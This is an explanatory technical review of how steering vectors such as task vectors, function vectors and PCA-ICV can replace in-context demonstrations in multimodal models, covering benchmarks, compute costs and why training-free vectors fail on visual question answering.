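# Steering vectors as a substitute for in-context demonstrations in large multimodal models

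## How demonstrations adapt a multimodal model, and what they cost

A large multimodal model (LMM) is a language model that also takes images as input. Given a photograph and a question about it, the model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People can adapt such a model to a new task, without changing its weights, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt before the input they want answered. This is called in-context learning (ICL). Each worked example, or demonstration, contains an image, a question and the right answer. The input that follows, which has no answer, is the query. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, and a k-shot prompt has k.

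Demonstrations with images make prompts long, because an image takes up far more of a prompt than a sentence does. The model also normally processes every demonstration again for each new query. Several research groups have therefore tried to replace the demonstrations with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state to reproduce their effect. This can work on simple text tasks, such as naming a country's capital. On questions about images, steering vectors that need no training often fail, and researchers disagree about why. Much of the disagreement is about where inside the model the demonstrations act.

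### From an image to an answer

Most LMMs, often called vision-language models, share a design. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) describes it in four stages. First, a vision encoder turns the image into a set of feature vectors. Second, a connector, often a small neural network, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words, so that they behave like extra tokens. Third, the language model passes the whole sequence through its layers. Fourth, the unembedding matrix turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

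At every layer each token has a hidden state, the vector that represents it at that point. A layer adds to the hidden states and does not overwrite them. Writing $H^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden states after layer $\ell$:

$$\tilde H^{(\ell)} = H^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(H^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad H^{(\ell)} = \tilde H^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(\tilde H^{(\ell)})$$

The attention step moves information between tokens. The MLP, a feed-forward network, then processes each token separately. Attention runs in several parallel units called attention heads. In each head, a token has a query vector $q$ (not the query in the prompt), which the head compares with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones. The comparisons give weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. This output is $\mathrm{softmax}(qK^\top)V$, where the matrices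 $K$ and $V$ contain the stacked keys and values, and a scaling constant is omitted.

The next-token probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$, where $h$ is the last token's hidden state after the last layer and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. So a demonstration near the top of the prompt can affect the answer only through the information that attention heads carry from it into the states of later tokens.

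This description fits Idefics2-8b, an open model from Hugging Face. Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues built it by joining a vision encoder called SigLIP to the language model Mistral-7B, as they describe in *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024). Their connector condenses 729 feature vectors per image into 64 visual tokens, which sit in the same sequence as the text. Other models use more tokens. Laurençon and colleagues give a range of 576 to 2,890 per image, and the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) also puts a single high-resolution image in the thousands.

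The older Idefics-9b, which *OBELICS* (2023) introduced, takes in images through cross-attention instead of placing them in the text sequence. In this design, extra attention layers sit between the language model's own layers, typically one after every four. Their query vectors come from the text, and their keys and values come from the image. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) explains the design in detail. Most newer models, including Idefics2, put image tokens in the text sequence. Much of the research on steering vectors uses Idefics-9b, Idefics2 or both, and a method that works on one does not always work on the other.

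### A question with two demonstrations

A two-shot prompt for visual question answering looks like this, with descriptions in brackets standing in for the images:

```
Image: [a dog on a beach]
Question: Is the dog wearing a collar?
Answer: yes

Image: [a city street]
Question: What color is the bus?
Answer: red

Image: [a stop sign]
Question: How many sides does the STOP sign have?
Answer:
```

*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) reproduces the last question from a standard benchmark. The two demonstrations above it are only illustrative. The model continues the text after the final "Answer:", and the hidden state at that last position determines the first token of the reply. The demonstrations at least show that a reply should be a word or two long, but whether they convey more than a format is disputed.

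### Benchmarks and scores

The stop-sign question comes from VQAv2, a large collection of open-ended questions about photographs, sorted by type of answer. Ding and colleagues tested their models on 10,000 of these questions, of which 3,654 were yes/no, 1,386 asked for a number and 4,960 were classed as "other". A model that answers only "yes" or "no" can therefore still earn credit on more than a third of them.

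OK-VQA's questions require knowledge from outside the image, and its validation set has 5,046 of them. VizWiz collects questions from blind people about photographs they took. Some of the photographs do not contain the answer, so the correct reply to those questions is "unanswerable". In the COCO captioning benchmark, the model describes an image instead of answering a question, and the benchmark supplies several human-written captions for comparison.

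The three question-answering benchmarks use VQA accuracy, which compares a reply with answers from ten people. A reply gets full credit if at least three of them gave the same answer, and roughly a third of the credit for each match if fewer did. The wording has to match, so a correct reply can still score badly. For an OK-VQA question about the black vegetable on a pizza, eight annotators wrote "olives" and two wrote "olive", so "olive" gets about two thirds of the credit and a full sentence that mentions olives gets none.

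Papers usually score captions with CIDEr, which rewards words and short phrases that also appear in the human captions and gives rarer phrases more weight. They usually multiply the score by 100, but it is not a percentage, and good models exceed 100. CHAIR measures how often captions name objects that are not in the image. CHAIRs is the share of captions that name an absent object, and CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that refer to one.

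### What demonstrations add

Demonstrations can help a great deal. *OBELICS* reports that Idefics-9b's score on OK-VQA rose from 38.4% with no demonstrations to 45.4% with four and 49.6% with 32. Its captioning score rose from 46.0 to 93.0 CIDEr with the first four demonstrations and hardly changed after that. On VQAv2, 32 demonstrations raised its score only from 50.9% to 57.9%.

The size of that last gain varies between evaluations. *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same model scored 56.18% on VQAv2 with 32 demonstrations, close to the earlier figure, but only 29.25% with none, a gain of 27 points. The two evaluations used different parts of the dataset, but this hardly seems enough to explain why their zero-shot scores differ by more than 20 points when their 32-demonstration scores differ by less than 2. Differences in the zero-shot prompt, or in how each team trimmed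 the output before scoring it, are likelier causes. Whatever the cause, zero-shot scores are an unreliable baseline, and a method that beats one by a wide margin may have done little more than correct the format of the answers.

### What they cost

Ding and colleagues measured the cost on Idefics2 with VQAv2 questions, using one Nvidia H200 processor and one query at a time.

| Demonstrations | Prompt tokens | Time to first token (ms) | Peak memory (GiB) |
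|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 98 | 16.5 |
| 8 | 1,026 | 1,430 | 29.8 |
| 16 | 1,922 | 2,854 | 43.0 |
| 32 | 3,717 | 5,877 | 68.7 |

Each demonstration adds about 112 tokens, 64 of them for the image, and about 180 milliseconds. With 32 demonstrations, the user waits 60 times as long for the first token. Almost all of the delay comes from processing the prompt. Once the answer has started, each token takes 26.1 milliseconds, compared with 23.9 without demonstrations.

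Idefics2 uses relatively few tokens per image because its connector condenses images heavily. LLaVA-Interleave-7B, another model that Ding and colleagues tested, uses 729, so the images in 32 demonstrations alone would take up more than 23,000 tokens. Demonstrations are also computationally demanding in models that use cross-attention. On Idefics-9b, Peng and colleagues found that a 32-shot prompt needs about 25 times as much computation as a steering vector does.

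These measurements apply when the model processes the demonstrations again for every query. An operator who uses the same demonstrations each time could store their keys and values once and reuse them, which would remove most of the wait. The stored data would still take up memory, and every new token would still attend to it. This does not work if the operator picks new demonstrations to suit each query.

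### Which demonstrations, and how many

Results depend on which demonstrations are chosen, which is a reason to choose them anew for each query. A common approach is to retrieve demonstrations whose images resemble the query image. In *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared this with random choice on Idefics-9b and Idefics2. Their results show that a selection method that helps one model can hurt its successor. On Idefics-9b, retrieval scored higher on all three benchmarks, by 1.89 points on VQAv2, 2.63 points on OK-VQA and 4.75 CIDEr points on COCO. On Idefics2, it scored only 0.24 points higher on VQAv2, and it scored 1.95 points lower on OK-VQA and 11.07 CIDEr points lower on COCO.

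Copying may be part of the explanation. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues found that retrieval improved Idefics-9b's results on most visual question answering benchmarks by 2 to 5% and on classification by 10 to 50%. But the model did little better than a majority vote over the retrieved demonstrations' answers, and it tended to repeat the last demonstration's answer. Copying helps when a similar example has the right answer, but in captioning it can lead the model to describe the example's photograph instead of the one it was asked about.

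Adding more demonstrations can also lower accuracy. In tests by Ding and colleagues, Idefics2 scored 67.44% on VQAv2 with eight demonstrations, 67.56% with 16 and 53.77% with 32. Going from eight to 32 took four times as long and lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. (They tested the 16- and 32-demonstration prompts on only 1,000 questions, but a sampling error that large would be very surprising.) LLaVA-Interleave also declined, from 68.61% to 62.60%. Even four demonstrations lowered the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 54.5% to 43.0% on OK-VQA, though they raised it from 48.1% to 54.5% on VizWiz.

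Demonstrations can increase hallucination as well as reduce accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues gave 32 captioning demonstrations to Idefics-9b, the share of captions that named an absent object rose from 5.93% to 16.78%. The captions also named more of the objects that were present, up from 30.72% to 42.59%.

Rostami reported the steepest losses in August 2026, and used the term "in-context collapse" for a fall in accuracy as demonstrations accumulate. In the clearest case, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, sorted images from the CIFAR collection into four categories. Its accuracy fell from 94% with no demonstrations to 38% with 64 correctly labelled ones, where guessing would give 25%. The model still produced valid category names throughout, so formatting errors don't explain the loss.

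"Accumulate" is slightly misleading here, though, because the first demonstration caused most of the drop in accuracy. It took accuracy from 94% to 43%, and the model then repeated that demonstration's label for 83% of the test images. Accuracy recovered to 61% with a second demonstration, then settled in the low forties and later drifted down. An overly long prompt is therefore not the main cause.

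The effect also varies a lot between models and tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 96% on the same CIFAR task with eight demonstrations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger commercial model from Anthropic, dropped from 88% to 12% with four demonstrations and then partly recovered. Qwen2-VL-2B itself lost only 8 points on VQAv2, from 70% to 62%, and improved on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Rostami argues that demonstrations hurt when they compete with something the model already does confidently, and help when they supply a missing answer format. The results fit this explanation, but the test sets were small (25 images per run for most models), so only the large drops deserve much weight.

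### From demonstrations to a vector

Existing methods such as LoRA and prompt tuning can adapt a model to a task without long prompts. LoRA trains small low-rank matrices and adds them to the model's weight matrices, which stay fixed. Prompt tuning leaves the weights unchanged and trains a few artificial tokens, 20 in the tests by Ding and colleagues, which then go into every prompt.

A steering vector intervenes at a different place, the hidden states. Demonstrations reach the answer only through attention, and Jiang and colleagues describe their effect there as a shift: the output of an attention head for a query token equals what it would have been without demonstrations, plus a correction. If the correction were much the same for every query in a task, one could work it out once, store it as a vector $v$, and add it while the model reads the bare query:

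$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Some methods compute $v$ from the model's activations on a set of demonstrations, and others fit it by gradient descent. In both cases the prompt stays at its zero-shot length. For Idefics2, a single vector has 4,096 numbers and takes up 16 KiB, so one vector for each of the model's 32 layers takes up 512 KiB in total.

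## Reading a steering vector off the demonstrations without training

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to run the model on a prompt with demonstrations and copy part of its internal state. This works only if the model stores what it learned from the demonstrations in one place, in a form that does not depend on the query. In 2023, several groups found evidence that language models do this.

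Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, describe in-context learning as two steps. First, the model turns the demonstrations $D$ into a vector $\theta(D)$ that represents the rule they follow. Then it applies that rule to the query $x$, without going back to the demonstrations:

$$\text{model}(D, x) = f(x;\, \theta(D))$$

Hendel and colleagues concluded that "ICL functions by compressing a given training set into a single task vector". A model would not have to work this way, because attention lets every layer read both the demonstrations and the query. The model could instead compare the query with each demonstration and copy the answer of the closest match, in which case no single vector would capture the task.

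Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) independently reached a similar view in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They compare the vector to a function reference in a computer program, a short pointer that makes a procedure run but does not carry it out. On this view, the model already stores the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, and the vector only has to select the operation "name the capital". That would explain how a few thousand numbers could replace a long prompt. Bau (2023), in a post also titled *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, adds that one can make such vectors from examples, use them in other contexts and combine them by vector arithmetic.

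### The task vector

Suppose the task is to name a country's capital. To make a task vector, Hendel and colleagues would give the model a few demonstrations and then a country whose capital nobody needs to know:

```
France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Peru →
```

Peru is a dummy query, which keeps the real query out of the vector. The task vector is the hidden state of the last arrow after some middle layer $\ell$. To use it, they run the model on "Italy →" with no demonstrations and, at layer $\ell$, replace the arrow's hidden state with the stored one:

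$$\theta = h^{(\ell)}_{\text{last}}(D, x'), \qquad h^{(\ell)}_{\text{last}}(x) \leftarrow \theta$$

Here $x'$ is the dummy query. The replacement affects one token at one layer. It erases whatever the arrow's state contained about Italy, so the later layers must retrieve "Italy" from the earlier token through attention and combine it with the rule. If the vector held only the answer to the dummy query, the model would reply "Lima".

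Hendel and colleagues tested this on 18 tasks, which involved manipulating letters, translating single words, changing a word's grammatical form or finding its opposite, and recalling facts. They used seven open language models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, all small by current standards. On average, the models kept about 80 to 90% of their accuracy when the task vector replaced the demonstrations in the prompt. With neither, they reached only 10 to 20%. When naming capital cities, GPT-J scored 72% with the vector, 80% with demonstrations and 19% with neither.

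Accuracy dropped much more on some tasks. GPT-J converted capital letters to lowercase perfectly with demonstrations but only 46% of the time with the vector. The accuracy of the smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, fell from 76% to 26% on translating English words into Spanish.

In a second experiment, Hendel and colleagues tested whether the inserted vector still dominates when the prompt contains demonstrations of a different task. With demonstrations that put verbs in the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two similar conflicts between letter tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. This is good evidence that the later layers rely mostly on the state at the last token, at least on tasks this simple.

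### The function vector

A hidden state at the last token mixes everything that the earlier layers have written there. Todd and colleagues tried to isolate the part that carries the task. Since only attention heads move information between tokens, they looked for the heads that matter most:

1. They ran the model on 100 ten-shot prompts for a task and averaged each head's output at the last token. For head $j$, this average is $\bar a_j$.
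2. They shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that France might be paired with Tokyo. The model could no longer infer the rule and became less likely to give the right answer.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts again, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

$$\text{effect}_j = p(y \mid a_j := \bar a_j) - p(y)$$

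4. They averaged these effects over many tasks and kept the heads with the largest ones. In GPT-J, they kept 10 heads out of 448.

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the chosen heads $\mathcal{A}$. Todd and colleagues add it to the hidden state of the last token, about a third of the way up the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J):

$$v = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_j, \qquad h^{(\ell)}_{\text{last}} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)}_{\text{last}} + v$$

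For capitals, the averages come from prompts that list countries with their capitals, and the resulting vector is added to the last token's state in the bare prompt "Q: Italy A:". Adding the vector, rather than replacing the state, preserves the information about Italy already in that state.

The search for heads takes a lot of computation. In GPT-J it covered 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each and took about 200,000 runs of the model. But the same heads are used for every task, so a new task only requires new averages.

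Across six tasks with no demonstrations in the prompt, the function vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the much larger Llama 2 70B. GPT-J did best on capitals (83.2%) and worst on putting verbs in the past tense (19.7%). On a few other tasks, including synonyms and judging a review's sentiment, the vector had little effect. These scores count only queries the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they are best read as the share of in-context learning the vector recovers. By that measure, GPT-J's task vector for capitals recovered about 90% (72 out of 80).

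The vector did far better when the prompt also contained ten demonstrations with shuffled answers, raising GPT-J's score from 39.1% to 90.8%. Those prompts show what an answer looks like but not which rule connects it to the question. The function vector may therefore do worse in a bare prompt partly because it lacks the answer format.

Todd and colleagues also tried adding the average of the last token's hidden states, which is close to a task vector except that a task vector replaces the state. On bare prompts, this brought GPT-J to only 9.5% accuracy. For antonyms, the best layer gave 24.3%, whereas Hendel and colleagues got 68% from the same model by replacing the state. The two groups used different prompts and word lists, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that adding and replacing are not interchangeable.

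Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Adding the vector for capitals changed GPT-J's continuation of "When you think of Netherlands," from tulips, windmills and cheese to Amsterdam. Vector arithmetic worked on some tasks. Todd and colleagues made a vector for "name the capital of the last country in this list" by adding and subtracting the vectors for three simpler tasks. It reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations and 15% for a function vector extracted directly. The same method reached only 6% on translating the last word of a list into French, compared with 45% for demonstrations.

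### The PCA in-context vector

Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou introduced a third method, the in-context vector, later in 2023. For each demonstration, they take the difference between the model's representation of the input alone ("France") and its representation when the answer is included ("France", "Paris"). Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the main direction that these differences share. Peng and colleagues call the result PCA-ICV.

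If $d_i$ is the difference for demonstration $i$, then

$$v = \mathrm{PC}_1(d_1, \dots, d_k), \qquad h^{(\ell)}_t \leftarrow h^{(\ell)}_t + \alpha v^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ and layer } \ell$$

where $\mathrm{PC}_1$ is the first principal component, $v^{(\ell)}$ is its part for layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The addition pushes every state in the prompt "Italy" in the direction that separates answered from unanswered questions.

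For tasks like this one, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, modified the contrast by pairing "Q: France A: Paris" with "Q: France A:" followed by a few random words. Both versions then have words after "A:", but only the first has the right answer.

The three methods differ in where they take the vector from and how much of the model they touch:

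| | Task vector | Function vector | PCA-ICV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from | Last token's hidden state | Average outputs of selected heads | Difference made by the answer |
| Tokens changed | Last | Last | All |
| Layers changed | One, near the middle | One, about a third of the way up | All |
| Operation | Replaces | Adds | Adds |

### What the vectors contain

One way to inspect a vector is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's final state, and see which tokens get the highest scores. GPT-J's function vector for capitals gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. In LLaMA 13B, the top tokens for the task vector include "Paris" and three words that never appeared in the prompt: "capital", "cities" and "administrative".

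The vector may only make a set of likely answers more probable. Todd and colleagues tested this by building new vectors that gave the original's top 100 tokens the same scores. On the capitals task, the new vector reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original, so making likely answers more probable is enough to recover much of the performance on that task. On antonyms, it reached 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

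Antonyms also rule out the simpler explanation that the vector shifts a word's meaning by a fixed amount. If adding $v$ turned "big" into "small", and adding it again turned "small" into "big", then $v$ would have to be zero. The later layers must do further processing. In line with this, function vectors have almost no effect when added near the end of the model.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports the idea of a compact task state with evidence from small transformers. Each task was to continue sequences generated by one particular random process. During training, the models formed vectors that clustered by task and encoded how probable each task was given the sequence so far. This fits the function-reference account well, since the vector identifies a known task rather than describing a new one.

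In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found that the two were nearly orthogonal. A function vector therefore depends heavily on the format of the prompts it is extracted from. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some of the attention heads that contribute to a function vector lower the score of the right answer on one task and raise it on another, even though the summed vector induces the task.

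*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. It would then be closer to a blended example than to an abstract rule.

### The same tasks in 2026

In 2026, Ding and colleagues reran the 18 tasks on five of the older models, using the original code for each method. They left out PCA-ICV. The table gives accuracy in percent.

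| Model | Zero-shot | Function vector | One-shot | Task vector | 15-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 13.1 | 40.7 | 60.4 | 75.6 | 90.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 10.9 | 42.4 | 65.0 | 75.5 | 90.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 11.4 | 42.2 | 64.5 | 75.0 | 91.0 |
| LLaMA 7B | 17.1 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 80.4 | 90.6 |
| GPT-J 6B | 10.2 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 72.4 | 91.0 |
| Average | 12.5 | 48.2 | 64.3 | 75.8 | 90.8 |

The task vector closed about 81% of the gap between zero-shot and 15-shot accuracy, which agrees with the 2023 results. The function vector closed less than half of the gap and did worse on every model than a single demonstration in the prompt. Ding and colleagues chose the layer separately for each task with both methods, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the function vector's low accuracy. Its 56.3% on GPT-J is also close to what Todd and colleagues found on their own six tasks.

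Even the task vector is 11 points less accurate than five demonstrations, which averaged 86.8%. On short text tasks like these, five demonstrations add only a few dozen tokens, so replacing them with the vector saves little. The vector would be much more useful if it worked as well on prompts full of images.

The averages weight each task by its number of test questions. Four of the letter tasks have only 12 or 13 questions each, while others have up to 200, so the results mostly reflect translation, grammar and facts.

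### The choices that remain

Training-free methods avoid gradient descent, but they still require choosing a layer, usually by trying many on labelled examples. Hendel and colleagues used a development set for this, and Ding and colleagues set aside up to 64 examples per task. A function vector also requires choosing attention heads. Todd and colleagues used 10 in GPT-J, because most tasks gained little from more, and 100 in Llama 2 70B. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaces their search with a simpler rule that picks the heads whose output on the task differs most from their average output on general text.

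The strength of the vector is another choice, except with task vectors, which replace the state outright. Todd and colleagues add the function vector unscaled, and when Brumley and colleagues tried to scale it, the model's text became incoherent. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) nevertheless tests a range of strengths and layers for function vectors taken from a single prompt. PCA-ICV always needs a strength setting, and Brumley and colleagues found none that suited every task. Low values often had too little effect, and the value at which the text became incoherent varied widely between tasks.

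The form of the demonstrations also affects accuracy. Brumley and colleagues followed the original PCA-ICV procedure closely on a word-capitalization task and got 25.9% accuracy, slightly below the model's 28.8% without a vector. Contrasting right answers with random words raised accuracy to 66.5%.

All this tuning uses labelled examples, which could also train a vector. A comparison between training-free and trained vectors is fair only if it counts these tuning examples.

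### Different vectors for different tasks

Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors and PCA-ICV, mostly on Llama 2-Chat 7B. Four tasks had exact answers: antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalization. Two required a change of tone, either making a toxic sentence harmless or following a negative review with something positive.

Function vectors outperformed PCA-ICV on all four exact tasks, reaching 97.1% on capitalization. The result is solid because Brumley and colleagues tuned PCA-ICV's strength and number of demonstrations but did no such tuning for function vectors.

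PCA-ICV did best on tone. In one set of runs, it raised the share of positive continuations from 23.8% to 86.5%, while the function vector lowered it to 15.4%. But PCA-ICV also made the text much more repetitive, and the 86.5% covers only outputs that passed a minimum test of variety. On another model, one reply steered with the same kind of vector contained only line breaks and the letter A. Simpler contrast pairs, closer to the original method, kept the text more fluent but steered it somewhat less.

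The uneven tuning may also explain part of the gap on tone. Moving the function vector to a later layer improved its results on these two tasks by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers improved them by up to 21%.

Brumley and colleagues trace the difference to the attention heads. Function vectors did well on tasks where a few heads had a large effect on the answer, such as capitals. For removing toxicity, even the 20 most important heads had little effect, so their summed output held little information about the task. PCA-ICV does not depend on finding such heads, but a single broad direction seems too imprecise for a task with one exact answer.

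### What the successful tasks have in common

In each of the 18 tasks on which task vectors do well, one rule covers every query. The answers are short, usually a single token, so the vector only has to get that token right. The answers are also all of the same kind. The answer to a question about capitals, for example, is always a city, so a vector that makes city names more likely helps with every query in that task.

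Hendel and colleagues acknowledged these limits and wrote that more complex tasks might need more than one vector. Visual question answering is one such task. As Peng and colleagues point out, "What is this?" requires the model to recognize an object and "How many are there?" requires it to count, yet both questions belong to the same benchmark and would have to share one vector.

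## How training-free vectors fail on visual questions

Peng and colleagues tested the three training-free methods on visual question answering with Idefics-9b. For each benchmark, they computed a task vector and a PCA-ICV from 32 demonstrations, and a function vector from a small part of the validation data. The model then answered 10,000 randomly chosen VQAv2 questions and every question in the OK-VQA validation set, with a vector in place of the demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

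| | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 29.25 | 30.54 |
| Function vector | 30.21 | 31.02 |
| PCA-ICV | 34.75 | 30.59 |
| Task vector | 43.68 | 32.68 |
| 32-shot | 56.18 | 48.48 |

On VQAv2, the task vector closed 54% of the gap between zero-shot and 32-shot accuracy, PCA-ICV closed 20%, and the function vector closed 4%. On the 18 text tasks, the task vector closed about 81% of the equivalent gap. On OK-VQA, it closed only 12%, and the other two methods closed almost none.

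Even these figures are probably too high. Peng and colleagues tried nearly every layer for the task vector and function vector, and four strengths for PCA-ICV. The scores above are from the best of those runs, which Peng and colleagues appear to have picked using the same questions they used for the final score.

The function vector's one-point gain on VQAv2 is not evidence that it carries information about the task. As a control for a vector they had trained, Peng and colleagues also tested an untrained vector of small random numbers, added at every layer. The model scored 30.3% with the random vector, slightly more than with the function vector.

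The task vector's 14-point gain is far too large to be noise, but it is measured against an unusually low baseline. The score with the vector is 43.68%, still below the 50.9% that *OBELICS* reports for zero-shot.

### Idefics2 and captions

Jiang and colleagues later tested task vectors and function vectors on Idefics2 and added a captioning benchmark. They don't provide an independent check on the Idefics-9b results, because the two teams share five authors and their question-answering scores for that model are identical to the second decimal. The results on Idefics2 are new:

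| | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) | COCO (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.39 | 43.08 | 40.00 |
| Function vector | 36.47 | 34.58 | 75.24 |
| Task vector | 47.12 | 38.27 | 87.61 |
| 8-shot | 66.20 | 57.68 | 122.51 |

Both training-free vectors made Idefics2 less accurate on the two visual question-answering benchmarks, but the task vector more than doubled its captioning score. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that training-free methods fail to beat the zero-shot baseline on this model therefore holds only for question answering. The task vector also raised Idefics-9b's captioning score from 63.06 to 84.72, compared with 105.89 with 32 demonstrations.

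The task in captioning is the same for every image, so this result fits the idea that a training-free vector can carry a task that does not vary. But it also fits a vector that only makes the model write one short caption and stop. That change alone would raise the score a lot, because a score of 40 is so low for Idefics2 that the form of its captions must be partly to blame. Ding and colleagues got 80.54 from the same model without demonstrations.

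The same doubt applies to the losses on visual questions. Ding and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracies of 47.61% on VQAv2 and 29.52% on OK-VQA, again with the same model. Against those baselines, the task vector would show no change on VQAv2 and a gain of almost nine points on OK-VQA. This comparison is unfair because it mixes two evaluation set-ups, but it shows how easily the sign of the effect could change.

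The function vector's score on Idefics2 is also odd because Jiang and colleagues report the best of several layers, so even the least harmful layer they tried lowered VQAv2 accuracy by 19 points. On Idefics-9b, adding the function vector in the upper half of the model left accuracy within half a point of zero-shot, and function vectors also have almost no effect near the top of text-only models. Either the vector was much too large for Idefics2, or something else differed between the two runs. Ding and colleagues tested task vectors and PCA-ICV on an instruction-tuned version of Idefics2, using VizWiz, OK-VQA and three image classification tasks, and the results stayed close to zero-shot. The evidence is therefore stronger that training-free vectors fail to help Idefics2 with questions than that they harm it.

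A steering vector may not help a model that already recognizes the task. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that vectors built from task-recognition heads helped two Qwen models less than others, and attributes this to how well the Qwen models recognize tasks without demonstrations. Idefics2 has a much higher zero-shot score than Idefics-9b, so it may have less to gain for the same reason.

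If a vector does real harm, a poor fit can be enough to explain it. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) tested whether recent multimodal models can follow or override the evidence in an image. A learned vector raised accuracy from 14.7% to 37.7%, and a random vector lowered it to 5.9%. The random vector that did not harm Idefics-9b was tiny, so the size of a bad vector probably matters.

### The wrong answers

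Peng and colleagues also counted two kinds of bad answer on VQAv2. A yes/no hallucination is a "yes" or "no" in reply to a question that asks for something else, such as how many sides a stop sign has. A meaningless answer, such as a bare line break, has no usable content. The last column of the table is for LIVE, the vector they trained to imitate how the model behaves when given demonstrations.

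| Errors in 10,000 answers | Zero-shot | Function vector | PCA-ICV | Task vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no hallucinations | 5 | 7 | 4 | 111 | 3 |
| Meaningless, yes/no questions | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaningless, number questions | 2 | 2 | 522 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaningless, other questions | 257 | 247 | 2,072 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 264 | 256 | 2,600 | 111 | 5 |

Each training-free method makes different errors. The task vector produces yes/no hallucinations. Peng and colleagues write that it also tends to give meaningless answers to "other" questions, but their counts show none. PCA-ICV produces 2,596 meaningless answers and hardly any yes/no hallucinations. The function vector's errors are almost the same as those of the model without a vector, which suggests that it inherited them from the model.

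The task vector's hallucinations are striking, but they affect only 1.1% of the questions. Correcting all of them would raise accuracy by only about one point, while the task vector trails the 32 demonstrations by 12.5 points. Most of its wrong answers must be kinds of error that Peng and colleagues did not count, such as naming the wrong object or giving the right answer in the wrong words.

PCA-ICV's blank answers matter much more, accounting for about 40% of the credit it missed. VQAv2's mix of question types implies that PCA-ICV left around 42% of "other" questions and 38% of number questions without a usable answer. It still beat the zero-shot baseline by 5.5 points. On the 7,404 questions that received a meaningful answer, its accuracy was about 47%, compared with an equivalent figure of 30% without a vector. These two figures are not directly comparable, because about half of the 7,404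 were yes/no questions, which are easier to guess.

The zero-shot model may have had the information even when its answers were blank. Ding and colleagues found that Idefics2 often ranks the right answer's first token above those of the task's other answers but almost never produces it. Without intervention, LLaVA-Interleave predicts a token from the prompt template for almost every VQAv2 question. The decoding settings may also have contributed to the blank answers on Idefics-9b. Peng and colleagues capped answers at five tokens and chose among candidates by total probability without correcting for length, which favors short outputs.

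### Why "yes" and "no"

Peng and colleagues attribute these failures to the variety of the questions. They think a training-free vector captures only the simplest pattern in the demonstrations.

Averaging could produce this effect. Suppose that questions of type $t$ make up a share $p_t$ of the demonstrations and need a shift $v_t$. A method that averages over demonstrations gets

$$\bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t$$

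The average vector leans toward yes/no answers, even though about half of VQAv2's questions are of the "other" type. Two words cover nearly all the yes/no answers, so their contributions add up, while those of the "other" answers, which are spread over thousands of words, largely cancel out.

Peng and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to list each vector's top ten tokens. For the task vector, five are forms of "yes" or "no", and another is "Not". The rest are words that often open a sentence, such as "It" and "The". PCA-ICV's list has three forms of "yes" or "no", along with "none", "not" and "unknown". The function vector's top tokens are punctuation and small words such as "in" and "for". The trained vector's are mostly words from the prompt, such as "Question", "answer" and "Short".

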